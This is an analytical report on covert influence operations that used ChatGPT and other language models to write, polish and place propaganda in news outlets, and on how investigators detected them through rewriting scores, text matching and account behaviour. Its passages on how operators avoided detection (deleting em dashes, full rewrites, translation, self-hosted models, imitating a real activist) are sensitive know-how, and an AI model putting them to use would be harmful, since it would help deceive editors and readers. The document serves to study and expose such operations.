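To identify the model the operators had used, Icard and colleagues applied RAIDAR, a method Mao and colleagues published in 2024. It relies on the tendency of language models to change machine-written text less than human-written text when rewriting it, because machine-written text already has many of the word choices and sentence patterns that a model would introduce.

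The test worked as follows:

1. The researchers gave an article to a candidate model with a simple request in French, such as to polish or rewrite it.
2. They counted the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn the original into the new version. This number is the Levenshtein distance.
3. They divided the distance by the length of the longer version and subtracted the result from 1. If a rewrite needs 300 such changes and the longer version has 1,000 characters, the score is 0.7. Identical texts score 1.
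4. They repeated this with seven different requests and averaged the scores.
5. They did the same for all the PROPAGIA and SIPA articles and compared the two averages. If the candidate or a close relative had written PROPAGIA, it should have changed those articles less.

Three of the seven candidates were Llama 3 models: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two uncensored versions, Dolphin and Lexi, which Recorded Future had named as the most likely. The other four, which nobody suspected, were Mistral, Zephyr (a model built on Mistral), Gemma and Qwen.

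All three Llama models changed PROPAGIA less than SIPA, as predicted. But so did Mistral and Zephyr, and the difference was largest for Mistral. Gemma changed PROPAGIA more. Qwen showed no significant difference after the researchers adjusted for making seven comparisons.

This result has at least two possible explanations. CopyCop may have used a Mistral model as well as Llama, a possibility that Icard and colleagues raise. Or Llama and Mistral models may write so similarly that each makes few changes when rewriting the other's text. The researchers also describe the result as a shared signal that doesn't single out one model family. Choosing between these explanations would require a calibration test with French articles that each candidate model is known to have written. Differences in genre may also have affected the scores, because a model might rewrite a fact-filled newspaper report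 more heavily than a short opinionated piece, whoever wrote it.

The effect was also small. Whether an article came from PROPAGIA or SIPA accounted for only about 2% of the variation in articles' average scores, which is enough to detect across thousands of articles but not to identify the author of a single article. The method can only compare models that someone thinks to include, and each additional model takes an average of 95.5 hours on a high-end processor.

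RAIDAR thus adds modest support to the case for Llama 3, which rests mainly on Dougan's code and remarks. The program in the hacked data could be better evidence than either if it shows which model it calls.

### What an editor would have removed

An attentive editor would have removed much of this evidence in minutes. The problems in the Maxwell article were easy to see, since it began with the checklist and had a second headline halfway down, followed by another version of the same story. Even an automated search for phrases like "language model" or "rewrite" would have caught many leaks.

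| Clue | After careful editing | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Checklists, prompts and comments by the model | Gone | That a model was used |
| A stated knowledge cutoff | Gone | That a model was used and, roughly, which one |
| Few quotations, vague and negative wording | Reduced, if the editor adds reporting | That the text resembles propaganda |
| Rewriting scores | Probably weaker | That a model was used and perhaps its family |
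| The same facts and quotations as a same-day article | Mostly intact | Where the story came from |
| Shared certificates, servers and visitor-counting software | Intact | That the sites belong together |
| Payment records and private messages | Intact | Who ran and funded the sites |

The entry for rewriting scores is a prediction, because Icard and colleagues did not test edited articles. An editor's own sentences should be more like human text, so the candidate model would change them more. Several other detection methods also become less reliable after editing.

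The clues at the top of the table, which identify a text as machine-written, are the easiest to remove. Those at the bottom don't depend on the wording, so a careful editor could have hidden CopyCop's use of AI and investigators could still have connected the sites to Dougan. Icard and colleagues also warn that the absence of leaks in an article is not evidence that a human wrote it.

The operators may have skipped editing because it takes time. DCWeekly published an average of about 94 articles a day from April to November 2023. Checking each one for five minutes would take nearly eight hours a day, a full-time job for one person at one site. A state-funded operation could afford that for a few sites, but much less easily for 300.

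### More articles, but not better ones

In *Cheap Tricks* (2025), Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, analysts at the network-analysis company Graphika, reviewed nine influence operations, including CopyCop, Doppelganger and Spamouflage. AI had increased the speed and scale of production, but the results were still poor, with broken text, bad grammar, stiff synthetic presenters and generic websites. Most of the operations also attracted little engagement from real users. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy concluded that researchers' expectations of more sophisticated operations through AI were largely overstated.

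This seems to conflict with the DCWeekly survey, in which AI-written articles were about as persuasive as the copied ones, but the two studies measured different things. Graphika's analysts looked for visible flaws across text, images and video, while Wack and colleagues asked readers about 20 news articles. Paid survey respondents can agree with an article even if it is clumsy. The survey's standard of comparison was also low, because it compared the AI articles with DCWeekly's earlier ones rather than with good journalism.

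Assessments of CopyCop's reach differ as well. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy describe engagement with its posts as minimal, but note that VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, credited the operation with very high visibility. The split between rewritten news and invented stories probably explains part of the difference. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* found that the AI-generated content had seen limited amplification on social media. The stories that spread were mostly the invented ones, which influencers and other Russian networks promoted. Average engagement across all of CopyCop's articles would make the operation look weaker than it is, because most of them were never meant to go viral.

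Graphika's conclusion about quality is also subject to selection bias, because its analysts could only review operations that someone had already caught, and sloppy operations are easier to catch. They acknowledge that sophisticated state campaigns still exist. An operation that published a tenth as many articles and had someone read each one would leave fewer traces and be less likely to appear in such a review.

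## Edited ChatGPT drafts in Argentine and African news outlets

CopyCop's operators eventually ran models on their own servers, so no company had a record of the output. ChatGPT use does leave a record, which OpenAI's investigators can compare with what appears online. Two operations in the company's February 2026 report got ChatGPT text into real news outlets. Trolling Stone defended the alleged cult leader Konstantin Rudnev in Argentina, and No Bell, which focused on Africa, praised Russia and attacked its opponents. In each operation, the investigators found a published article that no longer had the long dashes in ChatGPT's version.

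### Trolling Stone in Argentina

On October 14 and 15, 2025, less than two weeks before their answer to Rolling Stone appeared, Trolling Stone's operators set up six Facebook Pages that posed as Argentine news outlets. They used ChatGPT to write general news items for these Pages, usually three or four paragraphs long. Separately, users posted the translated articles about Rudnev on the Pages, on Facebook, YouTube and Medium accounts about the case, and occasionally on Argentine news sites. They then used other ChatGPT accounts in the network to write comments on the articles, sometimes using different accounts for two comments under the same post.

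The operators also used ChatGPT to communicate with each other. The user in Pakistan wrote prompts in English, and the others mostly wrote in Russian. One of the Russian speakers had ChatGPT translate instructions into English, apparently for a colleague in Pakistan. The instructions covered how many posts to publish each day and how to make the fake accounts look convincing. OpenAI therefore had a copy of the operation's internal orders, which is much better evidence of coordination than similar wording in two posts.

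Users of some of the Russian-language accounts also asked ChatGPT for promotional material for women's groups, including messages to strangers, and some of it mentioned shamanism, yoga and meditation. Press reports have described such activities as ways of recruiting people into Rudnev's alleged cult. The requests would fit a campaign commissioned by someone with a personal interest in Rudnev, but OpenAI could not confirm what the groups were.

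### How the articles may have reached the outlets

The operation may have paid Argentine outlets to run its articles, since another Russian operation had already budgeted for such payments. Forbidden Stories, a network of investigative journalists, reported on internal documents from a group called "The Company", which reportedly spent around $280,000 on roughly 250 articles in more than 20 Argentine outlets, or about $1,100 per article. At least four of the bylines were fake. All 15 outlets that spoke to the reporters denied taking money from Russian agents, though an outlet could have dealt with a middleman without knowing who the client was. Nothing connects The Company to Trolling Stone.

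ChatGPT-written articles had reached Latin American news sites before. OpenAI's *Operation "Sponsored Discontent"* (2025) describes accounts, probably in China, that generated long Spanish-language articles. Almost all the sites that ran them credited an individual, and some linked that person to a Chinese company.

How the articles reached these outlets matters because Trolling Stone's Category 4 rating on the Breakout Scale depends on these placements. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) shows how such a rating can fall. The company had put Stop News, a Russian operation with fake news sites about Africa and the UK, in Category 3 because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. Other researchers, including the French agency VIGINUM, then found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had used technical flaws to add content to the sites without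 the administrators' knowledge, so OpenAI lowered the rating to Category 2. In Trolling Stone's case, editors may have published the articles willingly, been paid to publish them, or had no involvement.

### No Bell and Dr Godsin

The No Bell case centres on one ChatGPT account, probably in Russia. The name comes from an article arguing that Angola's president should win the Nobel Peace Prize. The user openly intended the article to antagonise Donald Trump's team. The user also wrote posts for Facebook Pages that posed as news outlets in South Africa, Ghana, Kenya and Angola. One of them, Kenya Watchtower, was previously called Farmtown5, so the operators had probably acquired it from a supplier of old Pages.

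The Pages had little reach. One had about 3,000 followers when Meta removed it, and three newer ones had almost none. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) briefly describes a Russian network that aimed AI-generated content at sub-Saharan Africa and presented it as grassroots news. Vanguard's *AI ‘expert’ exposed* (2026) reports the removal of 37 Facebook accounts and 29 Pages.

The user's long articles did better, and many appeared under the name Dr Manuel Godsin. Code for Africa, an organisation that investigates disinformation, checked his biography after OpenAI exposed him. Godsin supposedly had a master's degree in international crisis management from the University of Oslo, but the university told the investigators that it offered no such programme and had no record of a student with that name. His photograph belonged to a man in St Petersburg with a legal background. The research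 centre that supposedly employed him said it was founded in 2022, but its web domain was registered only in 2025.

OpenAI found Godsin's byline on 53 articles. According to Vanguard, Code for Africa confirmed 42 of them, which had been published 77 times across at least 27 websites. ADF Magazine, which covers African security, reports 38 articles and 73 publications, probably from an earlier stage of the same count. Of the 77 publications, 45 were on platforms associated with Independent Media, a large South African group. At least nine of its Godsin articles also reached Microsoft's news portal MSN through a partner programme, so an outlet that didn't check an author could give him an audience beyond its own readers.

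Some of these placements were probably commercial. The website The South African labelled its Godsin article as partner content and ran it under the name of its campaign manager. After the exposure, it removed the piece and promised tighter control over "paid content". Vanguard, a Nigerian newspaper group, had also published Godsin and took his articles down after Code for Africa contacted it.

In September 2025, two Independent Media newspapers ran a Godsin article suggesting that the United States was secretly sending aid to Orania, a whites-only Afrikaner town in South Africa. The article described satellite internet kits in boxes with the seal of the First Lady's office. The Sunday Independent retracted it on October 3, but the story had already spread, including through a YouTube channel with nearly two million subscribers.

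ChatGPT may not have written all 53 articles. OpenAI linked many of its user's articles to the Godsin byline, but it did not say how many of the 53 it had found in its records. Some were older, including one from September 2024, mentioned by Vanguard, that accused an American security company of destabilising the Central African Republic. It appeared within days of a similar accusation by African Initiative, a state-funded news agency in Moscow. A person or another model could have written that article. The persona links it to the operation, but linking it to ChatGPT would require a match in OpenAI's records.

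Russian operations were inventing African commentators before ChatGPT was released. *Umbrae Ex Machina* (2026), a joint investigation by Graphika and Code for Africa, identified 35 ghost reporters, whose bylines belong to no real journalist, and nine fake experts, whom articles quote as authorities. They were active between 2021 and 2026, and 138 websites published or quoted them. Graphika is highly confident that 38 of the 44 were fabricated. It is less sure of the other six, partly because some share their names with real experts. An editor who looked up one of those names would find the real expert, which would seem to confirm that the author exists.

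### What people changed in the drafts

The No Bell user pasted the manager's Russian-language edits into the chat. They are the best evidence in either operation that a person shaped a ChatGPT draft. OpenAI did not publish the edits, so outsiders can't tell whether the manager was correcting facts, changing the argument or adjusting the tone.

Where people edit a draft can matter as much to an investigator as how much they change. Because the edits here went through the chat, ChatGPT could produce the corrected version as well as the first draft, and OpenAI would have both. If the manager had rewritten the article in a word processor, the company would have had only the first draft.

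One Trolling Stone article was published almost exactly as ChatGPT had written it, but without the em dashes that many readers associate with AI writing. OpenAI took this as a sign that someone was trying to hide the text's origin. A No Bell article about Ukraine's refusal of a truce, published on a Ghanaian website, had also lost its em dashes, and the text was garbled because no commas or full stops had replaced them.

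The garbling looks more like a hasty deletion or a find-and-replace command that removed every dash, because a person rewriting the sentences would have repaired the gaps. It doesn't show who removed the dashes. An editor at the website or its publishing software could have done it, but the No Bell user is more likely, having asked ChatGPT on other occasions to avoid em dashes.

These cases show that people edited at least some of the drafts, but not how heavily. Manual rewriting is also the kind of editing OpenAI is least likely to detect, because it leaves less of the original draft to find.

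### How text matching works

OpenAI has not published its exact procedure for matching text. A simple version cuts a text into overlapping runs of, say, five words and counts how many also appear in a published article.

The operator in the earlier example wanted an article against a port contract. The sentences below are invented, and the count ignores punctuation.

| Version | Sentence | Five-word runs shared with the output |
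|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's output | The council signed the port contract in haste — and local fishermen will pay for it for decades. | 13 of 13 |
| Light edit | The council signed the port contract in haste and our fishermen will pay for it for decades. | 8 of 13 |
| Full rewrite | Fishing families face years of hardship because councillors rushed the harbour agreement. | 0 of 13 |

The light edit removes the dash, which doesn't affect the count, and changes "local" to "our", which breaks the five runs that contained "local". The first nine words and the last seven are unchanged. A 600-word article with dozens of such edits would still have many long matching passages, which two writers would almost never produce independently.

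The full rewrite makes the same argument as the original but shares only the word "the" with it. A search by meaning might still find the rewrite, but to connect it to ChatGPT, an investigator would need other evidence, such as an unusual detail that appears in both versions or a publication time that fits the account's activity.

Translation can also prevent a match between ChatGPT's output and a published article. Trolling Stone's users had ChatGPT translate the text, so OpenAI's records contained the Spanish version. If they had asked for an article in Russian and translated it into Spanish by hand, a search for the Russian words would not have found the published article.

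Even an exact match between a published article and ChatGPT's output doesn't show that the model composed the text. If a writer pastes in 600 words of his own, ChatGPT corrects six spelling mistakes, and he publishes the result, the article will match the output exactly although he wrote nearly every word. The provider can see this by reading the prompt, but someone told only that the article "matched" cannot.

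A user edited the refutation of Rolling Stone with ChatGPT the day before it was published. The timing fits an operation preparing an article for release and rules out the possibility that the user had pasted in something already public, but it does not show who or what wrote the first draft.

### Hiding the signs of AI

Removing em dashes does little to stop the provider from matching the text to its model's output, because the surrounding words are unchanged. The edit is aimed at readers and editors, but it removes only weak evidence of AI use, since human writers use em dashes too. Vanguard explains that models use them often because they were trained on edited and literary writing, where the dash is common.

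The practice appeared in fraud before OpenAI reported it in influence operations. In October 2025, OpenAI described a scam network, probably based in Cambodia, that had asked ChatGPT to leave out em dashes or had apparently deleted them by hand. The scammers seemed to know that people online had been discussing the dash as a sign of AI for months.

The same report covers a probably Chinese operation that posted about the South China Sea and left the em dashes in its tweets. OpenAI named it Nine—emdash Line, after the nine-dash line that marks China's territorial claims there. By February 2026, OpenAI had found two influence operations whose text lacked em dashes, too few to show a trend.

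The No Bell user went a little further and asked ChatGPT to write in the style of a human journalist. This may make an article more convincing to an editor, but it also gives the provider written evidence that the user wanted to hide how the text was made. Careful operators might avoid leaving that evidence by editing the text themselves, as the International Burke Institute's promoters could have done when they asked ChatGPT to hide their Russian.

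Mistakes can also mislead investigators into taking AI text for human work. Stop News used ChatGPT to write video scripts in Russian and translate them into French. A caption in one of its TikTok videos used "ces" ("these") instead of "ses" ("his" or "her"), which sounds the same. ChatGPT's translation had the right word, so OpenAI concluded that the caption had probably been transcribed from the audio and that nobody with good French had checked it. A reader who saw the mistake might well have thought a person wrote the script. The garbled article in Ghana could have the same effect.

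OpenAI had earlier judged that people wrote many of Spamouflage's posts, partly because the English was unidiomatic. That judgement calls for caution, because errors can enter a text after a model has written it. A whole post in awkward English is still better evidence of human authorship than one wrong word.

### Fish Food and the tweets from one prompt

OpenAI found its best matches between ChatGPT output and online posts in an operation whose users seem to have edited little. The operation, which OpenAI calls Fish Food, was a group of ChatGPT accounts linked to the Russian network Rybar. Its users typically wrote prompts in Russian and generated posts in several languages. Some of the posts appeared under Rybar's name. The main user also produced batches of short English comments, and OpenAI found exact copies of many of them on X and Telegram accounts with no declared connection to Rybar.

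In August 2025, for example, this user gave ChatGPT an article by REST Media, an outlet that outside researchers have linked to Rybar. The article accused Germany of building an influence network in Moldova. The user asked for a set of comments about it, and three Telegram channels each posted a different one with a link to the article. In another case, four Telegram accounts posted comments from a single batch, and two of the posts quoted two of the others, which would have looked like a conversation to a reader.

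Varying the wording normally makes a campaign harder to trace, as the experiment with paraphrased posts suggested. An outsider comparing the three comments about Germany would have found no copied sentences to link them, but OpenAI could see from its records that all three came from one prompt.

The records do not show whether the Fish Food user controlled the accounts or supplied text to the people who did. The accounts also seem to have posted material that OpenAI's models had not generated. A match between a post and model output is therefore evidence about that post, but much weaker evidence about the account's other posts.

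Six of the seven tweets in the batch turned up on different X accounts, and they give a rough indication of what made a post successful. The most popular had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least popular had 57 views, from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that the size of an account's following more likely explained the difference than the use of AI.

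That conclusion is reasonable. AI wrote all the tweets, so AI authorship can't explain why some did better than others. Follower counts don't fully explain the difference, though. The larger account had about 725 times as many followers but more than 2,600 times as many views, so it got more views per follower. The tweets were also worded differently and weren't randomly assigned to accounts. Without human-written tweets from the same accounts for comparison, it's impossible to tell from this batch whether AI text helped or hurt.

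Fish Food's records also include plans that may never have been carried out. The main user had ChatGPT translate a list of services that Rybar could offer to clients, including paid articles in French-language media. Another prompt was a request to edit a proposal for what looked like an election interference team in Africa, with local agents and large events. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched the proposals.

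OpenAI put Fish Food at the top of Category 3, below Trolling Stone, even though Rybar's main Telegram channel had 1.4 million subscribers and Trolling Stone's Facebook Pages typically had a few hundred followers. OpenAI had seen no mainstream outlet pick up Fish Food's content.

### A Chinese campaign without matching text

Text matching found no ChatGPT posts in the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. The ChatGPT text that OpenAI had in this case was mostly internal status reports on "cyber special operations", which a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to polish. Their readers were presumably the user's superiors.

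The investigators could still connect the reports to the campaign by searching for rare phrases that the user had typed. The later report's five main topics, including immigration, living costs and US tariffs, closely followed the six-part plan that ChatGPT had refused. The report also named a Japanese hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI found small numbers of posts with that hashtag on X, Blogspot and the art-sharing site Pixiv, starting in late October 2025. In November a version of the hashtag in more natural Japanese appeared, and one YouTube channel used both versions for copies of the same video.

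Another phrase linked the user to an older operation. The user mentioned a website that published dissidents' personal information and called it the "pro-Japan exhibition hall". The same phrase is the logo of a site that OpenAI connected to Spamouflage in 2024. Anyone could have copied that name from the site, but the user also knew about an obscure new hashtag and the plan behind it. Together these details are strong evidence that the user had inside knowledge of the operation.

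The evidence helps identify who was behind the activity, but not which AI models they used. According to the user's reports, teams in one Chinese province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two freely downloadable Chinese models, but OpenAI could not confirm this. On Pixiv, four of one account's five cartoons were marked as AI-generated, but this does not show which model made them.

The lack of a match is weaker evidence than a match would be. OpenAI would expect no match if the operators had used a Chinese model or written the posts themselves, but also if someone had thoroughly rewritten ChatGPT text from an account the company hadn't found. ChatGPT's refusal and the references to other models make the last explanation less likely.

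Claims about the scale of the work also come from the user. One report described 300 operators in a single province, and another update recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of these posts, or less than 0.3%, received more than 300 shares or comments. That figure is more believable than the claims of success, because an official trying to impress superiors would have little reason to invent such a poor result. The public traces of the Takaichi campaign were also weak. No video that OpenAI found on the YouTube channel had more than four views by late November.

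The user reported that social platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. The platforms had no ChatGPT posts to match, but they could see how the accounts behaved. Every covert influence network in Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) used generative AI in some form, from profile photos to automated comments, and Meta likewise identified them all through behaviour, technical indicators and links between accounts. The report covers only networks that Meta caught, so it can't show how many escaped these methods.

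## Iranian fake journalists who used ChatGPT to improve their articles

An Iranian operation brought English drafts to ChatGPT and asked for improvements, whereas the No Bell user had ChatGPT write articles and then pasted in a manager's edits. OpenAI named the Iranian operation Bogus Bylines in its October 8, 2026 report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which also covers a Russian front in Latin America.

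The operation published under seven invented names, which Mina (2026) lists in *Iran's Borrowed Faces*: Alice Johnson, Ericka Feusier, Ervin B. Hoskins, Jenny Williams, Michael Harrison, Noah Lamington and Sophia Gonzalez. Most were presented as American freelancers, though Lamington supposedly lived in New Zealand. OpenAI found almost 100 articles "published or syndicated" under these names across roughly a dozen outlets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, and more frequently after the US and Israel went to war with Iran in early 2026.

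### What the operators asked ChatGPT to do

For the long articles, an operator gave ChatGPT an English draft and asked, in Persian, whether it met a particular outlet's submission guidelines. ChatGPT suggested revisions, and the operator could accept them before asking for a cover email to the editor. The operators also had ChatGPT write a professional biography for Michael Harrison.

Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the operation also used ChatGPT to draft internal reports and generate batches of social media comments in English and Persian. ChatGPT wrote the comments and pitches, but it revised articles that already existed in some form.

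An earlier Iranian operation had relied on the model more heavily. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) describes accounts that generated whole articles, which investigators found on five websites. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) reports that the same operation later returned and used Persian prompts to produce short comments for X. The people behind Bogus Bylines also produced comments in bulk, but they sent their articles to established outlets that already had readers.

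### Who wrote the drafts

Nobody outside the operation, except perhaps OpenAI, seems to know who wrote the English drafts. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT to "pitch and polish" long articles, and Mina's account also starts with a finished draft, but neither identifies who wrote the draft.

The Washington Post described the articles as AI-generated, but its investigation reports that the users first created them in English and then asked ChatGPT to adapt them. This does not establish how the users created the English versions. The investigation is available in Ukrainian in Сизов (2026), *Іранські фейки, що створені ШІ, ативно публікуються в американських інтернет-виданнях*.

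The drafts could have come from a fluent English speaker in the operation, a hired writer, machine translation of Persian articles, or another company's model. The Persian prompts suggest that the people typing them were more comfortable in Persian, but many people who write good English still give instructions in their first language.

If a person wrote the drafts, the published articles are AI-polished human writing, but if another model wrote them, the articles may contain little human writing. Finding that AI had altered an article wouldn't show whether a person or a model wrote the draft, because ChatGPT revised it in either case. OpenAI's records would show how much ChatGPT changed, though not necessarily where the draft came from.

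The operators also may not have run all of the nearly 100 articles through ChatGPT, because OpenAI counted everything it found under the bylines, as it did with Dr Godsin's articles. Iran Journal reports that OpenAI had banned all the accounts by August 2026, yet articles continued to appear until October. Outlets may have been slow to publish pieces that ChatGPT had already revised, or the operators may have continued without it.

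### Ervin B. Hoskins

Hoskins's biography described him as "an American freelance writer", and he had accounts on X, Facebook, Instagram and Threads. His articles criticised American policy but were not crude propaganda. One in Modern Diplomacy discussed France's entry ban on the Israeli politician Itamar Ben Gvir. It criticised Ben Gvir and Washington's response while supporting Israel's security, according to i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026).

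In September 2026 a Hoskins column about the cost of the Iran war to Americans ran in the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly newspaper in a Florida county of about 15,000 people. The Washington Post found that the paper's publisher, David Adlerstein, had received it from PeaceVoice, a small organisation in Oregon that had been sending him opinion pieces for years. He rarely used them because his readers are mostly conservative, but this one struck him as thought-provoking rather than a harsh attack on Donald Trump. He saw no need to check who Hoskins was because he already knew PeaceVoice.

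Adlerstein's explanation suggests that the column's moderate tone helped it get published. It isn't clear whether that tone came from the original draft or from ChatGPT's revisions.

PeaceVoice also helped a Hoskins column about the business interests of Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law and envoy, reach several outlets. According to *Іран використовує ШІ для дискредитації США* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a report by the broadcaster RFE/RL, PeaceVoice published the column on June 12, and the American sites CounterPunch and LA Progressive reprinted it within days under similar headlines. The operators therefore needed to convince only one organisation to reach others that trusted it. If OpenAI counted each reprint, the operation produced fewer than 100 different texts.

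Middle East Monitor, a London-based site, published at least 21 articles under four of the invented names, including Hoskins. Posts under the Hoskins name also appeared on Daily Kos, a progressive American site, but in a community section where staff don't review posts before publication. The Daily Kos posts therefore aren't evidence of whether an editor would have accepted the articles.

### Checks on the author and checks on the text

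An editor who looked into Hoskins himself could have found good reasons for doubt. Checks on his writing would have been much less useful.

| Check | What an editor would have found | Would it have exposed Hoskins? |
|---|---|---|
| Location details on his social media profiles | An Instagram account based in Iran and an X account connected through a "West Asia android app" | Very likely, while the profiles were online |
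| OpenAI's image verification tool, used on his portrait | An image made with OpenAI's technology | Not alone, but it was a reason to ask questions |
| A video call and a reference from a known colleague | Unknown, as no editor is reported to have tried | Probably |
| A search for his name | Published articles and several matching profiles | No, the results would have been reassuring |
| Fact-checking | One-sided opinion on subjects that real journalists also covered | No |
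| An AI-text detector | At most, signs that a model had worked on the text | No |

The location details on Hoskins's social media accounts contradicted his biography most directly. The operators used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to reach ChatGPT, but the accounts still pointed to the Middle East. An American freelancer could be living there, but Hoskins's biography didn't mention it, and an editor could have asked him. Timing would also have mattered, because Meta removed the Instagram account in August, a month before the Florida column appeared.

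The portrait is weaker evidence, since some real writers use AI-generated pictures of themselves. Earlier fake columnists often used stolen photographs of real people. The Social Science Research Council's *Right-Wing Media Outlets Duped by a Middle East Propaganda Campaign* describes "Raphael Badani", whose pictures came from the blog of a startup founder in San Diego. A reverse image search can trace a stolen photograph to its source, but a newly generated face has no source to find. The verification tool helps with generated faces, at least those made with OpenAI's own models.

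A list of previous publications can mislead, because each outlet that accepts a persona makes the next one more likely to do so. The columnist "Amir Basiri" had 52 articles in the Washington Examiner and nine in Forbes, and The American Conservative's *Another Opinion Columnist Pushing War With Iran Who Doesn’t Actually Exist* concluded that he too appeared to be invented. Searching for a name can also fail when the name is common. Meta had come across "Michael Harrison" in March 2026, when it stopped an Iranian campaign, but an editor who searched for that name would have found many real people.

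The Kushner article shows why fact-checking would not have solved the problem. RFE/RL faulted it for giving little space to Kushner's defence and for suggesting, without clear evidence, that his finances influenced US policy on Iran. Both objections are fair, but they apply to many opinion columns by real people, and major American publications had investigated the same conflict of interest. As Mina points out, an article can make a legitimate criticism while hiding who prepared it.

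Confirming that a writer exists may not be enough if someone is impersonating them. Mina describes a separate Iran-related case in which an operator gave Claude about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and told it to imitate his writing. The operator used the results in private conversations, but the same method could produce an article for an editor. The activist's name and career would be real, and the style might match his. The editor would have to contact him through an address or phone number that didn't come from the pitch.

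An invented identity also doesn't prove that a writer is part of an influence operation. In 2025 Business Insider and Wired removed articles by "Margaux Blanchard", which were probably AI-generated, and it was unclear who was behind them. Someone might also invent a journalist to earn freelance fees. An editor who checked Hoskins's identity would have had reason to reject him, but wouldn't have learned that he was part of an Iranian campaign.

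### What polished English tells an editor

PeaceVoice already had a policy against AI when it distributed Hoskins's work, and it tightened the policy after OpenAI contacted it. A stricter ban might stop some articles like his if PeaceVoice can detect AI use or contributors admit to it. But an operator with good English could write the same argument without AI and submit it under a fake identity.

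The ban would also affect honest contributors. A journalist in Tehran or São Paulo may report well but write awkward English, and a chatbot can correct her grammar. Her article and Hoskins's could show the same signs of polishing. In a study by Röttger and colleagues, British adults also left most of the AI's wording in place, though most of them were presumably used to writing in English.

Hypothetically, suppose a website receives 1,000 submissions a year, ten of them from fake authors, and that all ten were polished with AI, along with 300 of the 990 honest submissions. Even a perfect detector of AI text would flag 310 articles, and only about 3% of them would have a fake author. Rejecting every flagged article would keep out all ten fake authors' submissions, but also 300 honest ones. A location check or a phone call might inconvenience the same honest writers, but most of them would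 pass.

Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped this operation produce language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thinks this would have been much harder for an Iranian operation a few years ago. That seems plausible for operators who prompt in Persian. However, the network behind Badani placed more than 90 opinion pieces in 46 publications in about a year, before ChatGPT existed. Operations that could find or pay for good writers could already publish in fluent English. ChatGPT probably made this cheaper, but outlets were failing to check their contributors properly long before it was released.

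Daily Kos had a rule against "Pretending to be someone you're not" but didn't check identities before posts went up. The site's founder, Markos Moulitsas, told the Washington Post that the campaign had been very damaging because users already accused people they disagreed with of being bots. If readers treat smooth prose as evidence of a foreign operation, they will make more such accusations, many against real people.

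### The articles reached further than the comments

OpenAI placed the articles in Category 4 on the Breakout Scale and the comments in Category 2. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that this difference fits a pattern across the 30 covert operations OpenAI has exposed. Those that got content into real media outlets tended to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts.

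The comments had the same political aims as the articles. They portrayed the United States as aggressive and Israel as an unreliable ally, and some promoted the operation's own articles. More than two dozen batches were hostile replies in Persian to Iran International, a broadcaster critical of the Iranian government. An article by "Sofia Gonzalez" in LA Progressive and CounterPunch accused the same broadcaster of helping create the impression that Iranians had welcomed the attacks on their country. The comments usually received only a few likes, many of them from the operation's own accounts.

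By contrast, one outlet that published the articles had nearly two million followers on Facebook. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI: Iran made fake journalists to send global media anti-US, Israel hoaxes* adds that it had about 355,000 on X and more than 544,000 on Instagram. OpenAI did not name the outlet, but the Facebook figure matches Middle East Monitor's. Some outlets shared the articles on their own accounts, so the operators reached people who did not follow Hoskins.

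Follower counts don't show how many people read an article. The Category 4 rating is also open to question, because it implies pickup by mainstream media, and i24NEWS describes the outlets as largely outside the mainstream. The articles clearly did better than the comments, but the available figures can't show by how much.

The operation's internal reports greatly overstated the comments' success by counting the views of the posts they appeared under, a method OpenAI called misleading. A comment under a post with 100,000 views would count as reaching 100,000 people, even if almost none of them scrolled down to it.

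Inflated figures like these could help a contractor impress a client, but they could also help a government employee impress a superior. They therefore only weakly support OpenAI's judgment that the activity "appeared consistent with a commercial actor running a for-hire influence campaign". OpenAI could not identify the actor. The Jerusalem Post's headline nevertheless attributes the fake journalists to Iran, and the Ukrainian version of RFE/RL's report to Iranian intelligence. OpenAI's published evidence places the ChatGPT accounts in Iran but doesn't establish who ordered or paid for the articles.

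## Two Russian fronts that published other people's research

Two Russian operations that OpenAI exposed in August and October 2026 used the work of real people, unlike the Iranian operation Bogus Bylines, which invented journalists to sign its articles. One filled a supposed think tank's website with articles copied from scholars, and the other paid researchers in Latin America to write new ones without telling them who they were working for. In both cases, people seem to have written most of the research, while the operations used ChatGPT for other tasks.

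### The International Burke Institute

The International Burke Institute (IBI) calls itself an "expert community", lists an address in Tel Aviv and publishes a "sovereignty index" that scores countries on their independence. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the people promoting it on social media used ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Russia.

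They prompted in Russian and mostly asked for posts in English. Some posts appeared on accounts with the institute's name and logo, and others on accounts that posed as ordinary users and did little except share IBI articles. One operator also wrote German posts for a Telegram channel called Lahme Ente ("lame duck"), which attacked Ukraine, the EU and the German government. Another operator made logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Türkiye.

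ChatGPT did not generate the articles on the website. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the site linked to experts and found that 34 were copies of texts published elsewhere. The other two may be original, or the investigators may not have found their sources. If the sample was random, the true share of copies is probably between 81% and 99%, but OpenAI didn't explain how it chose the 36.

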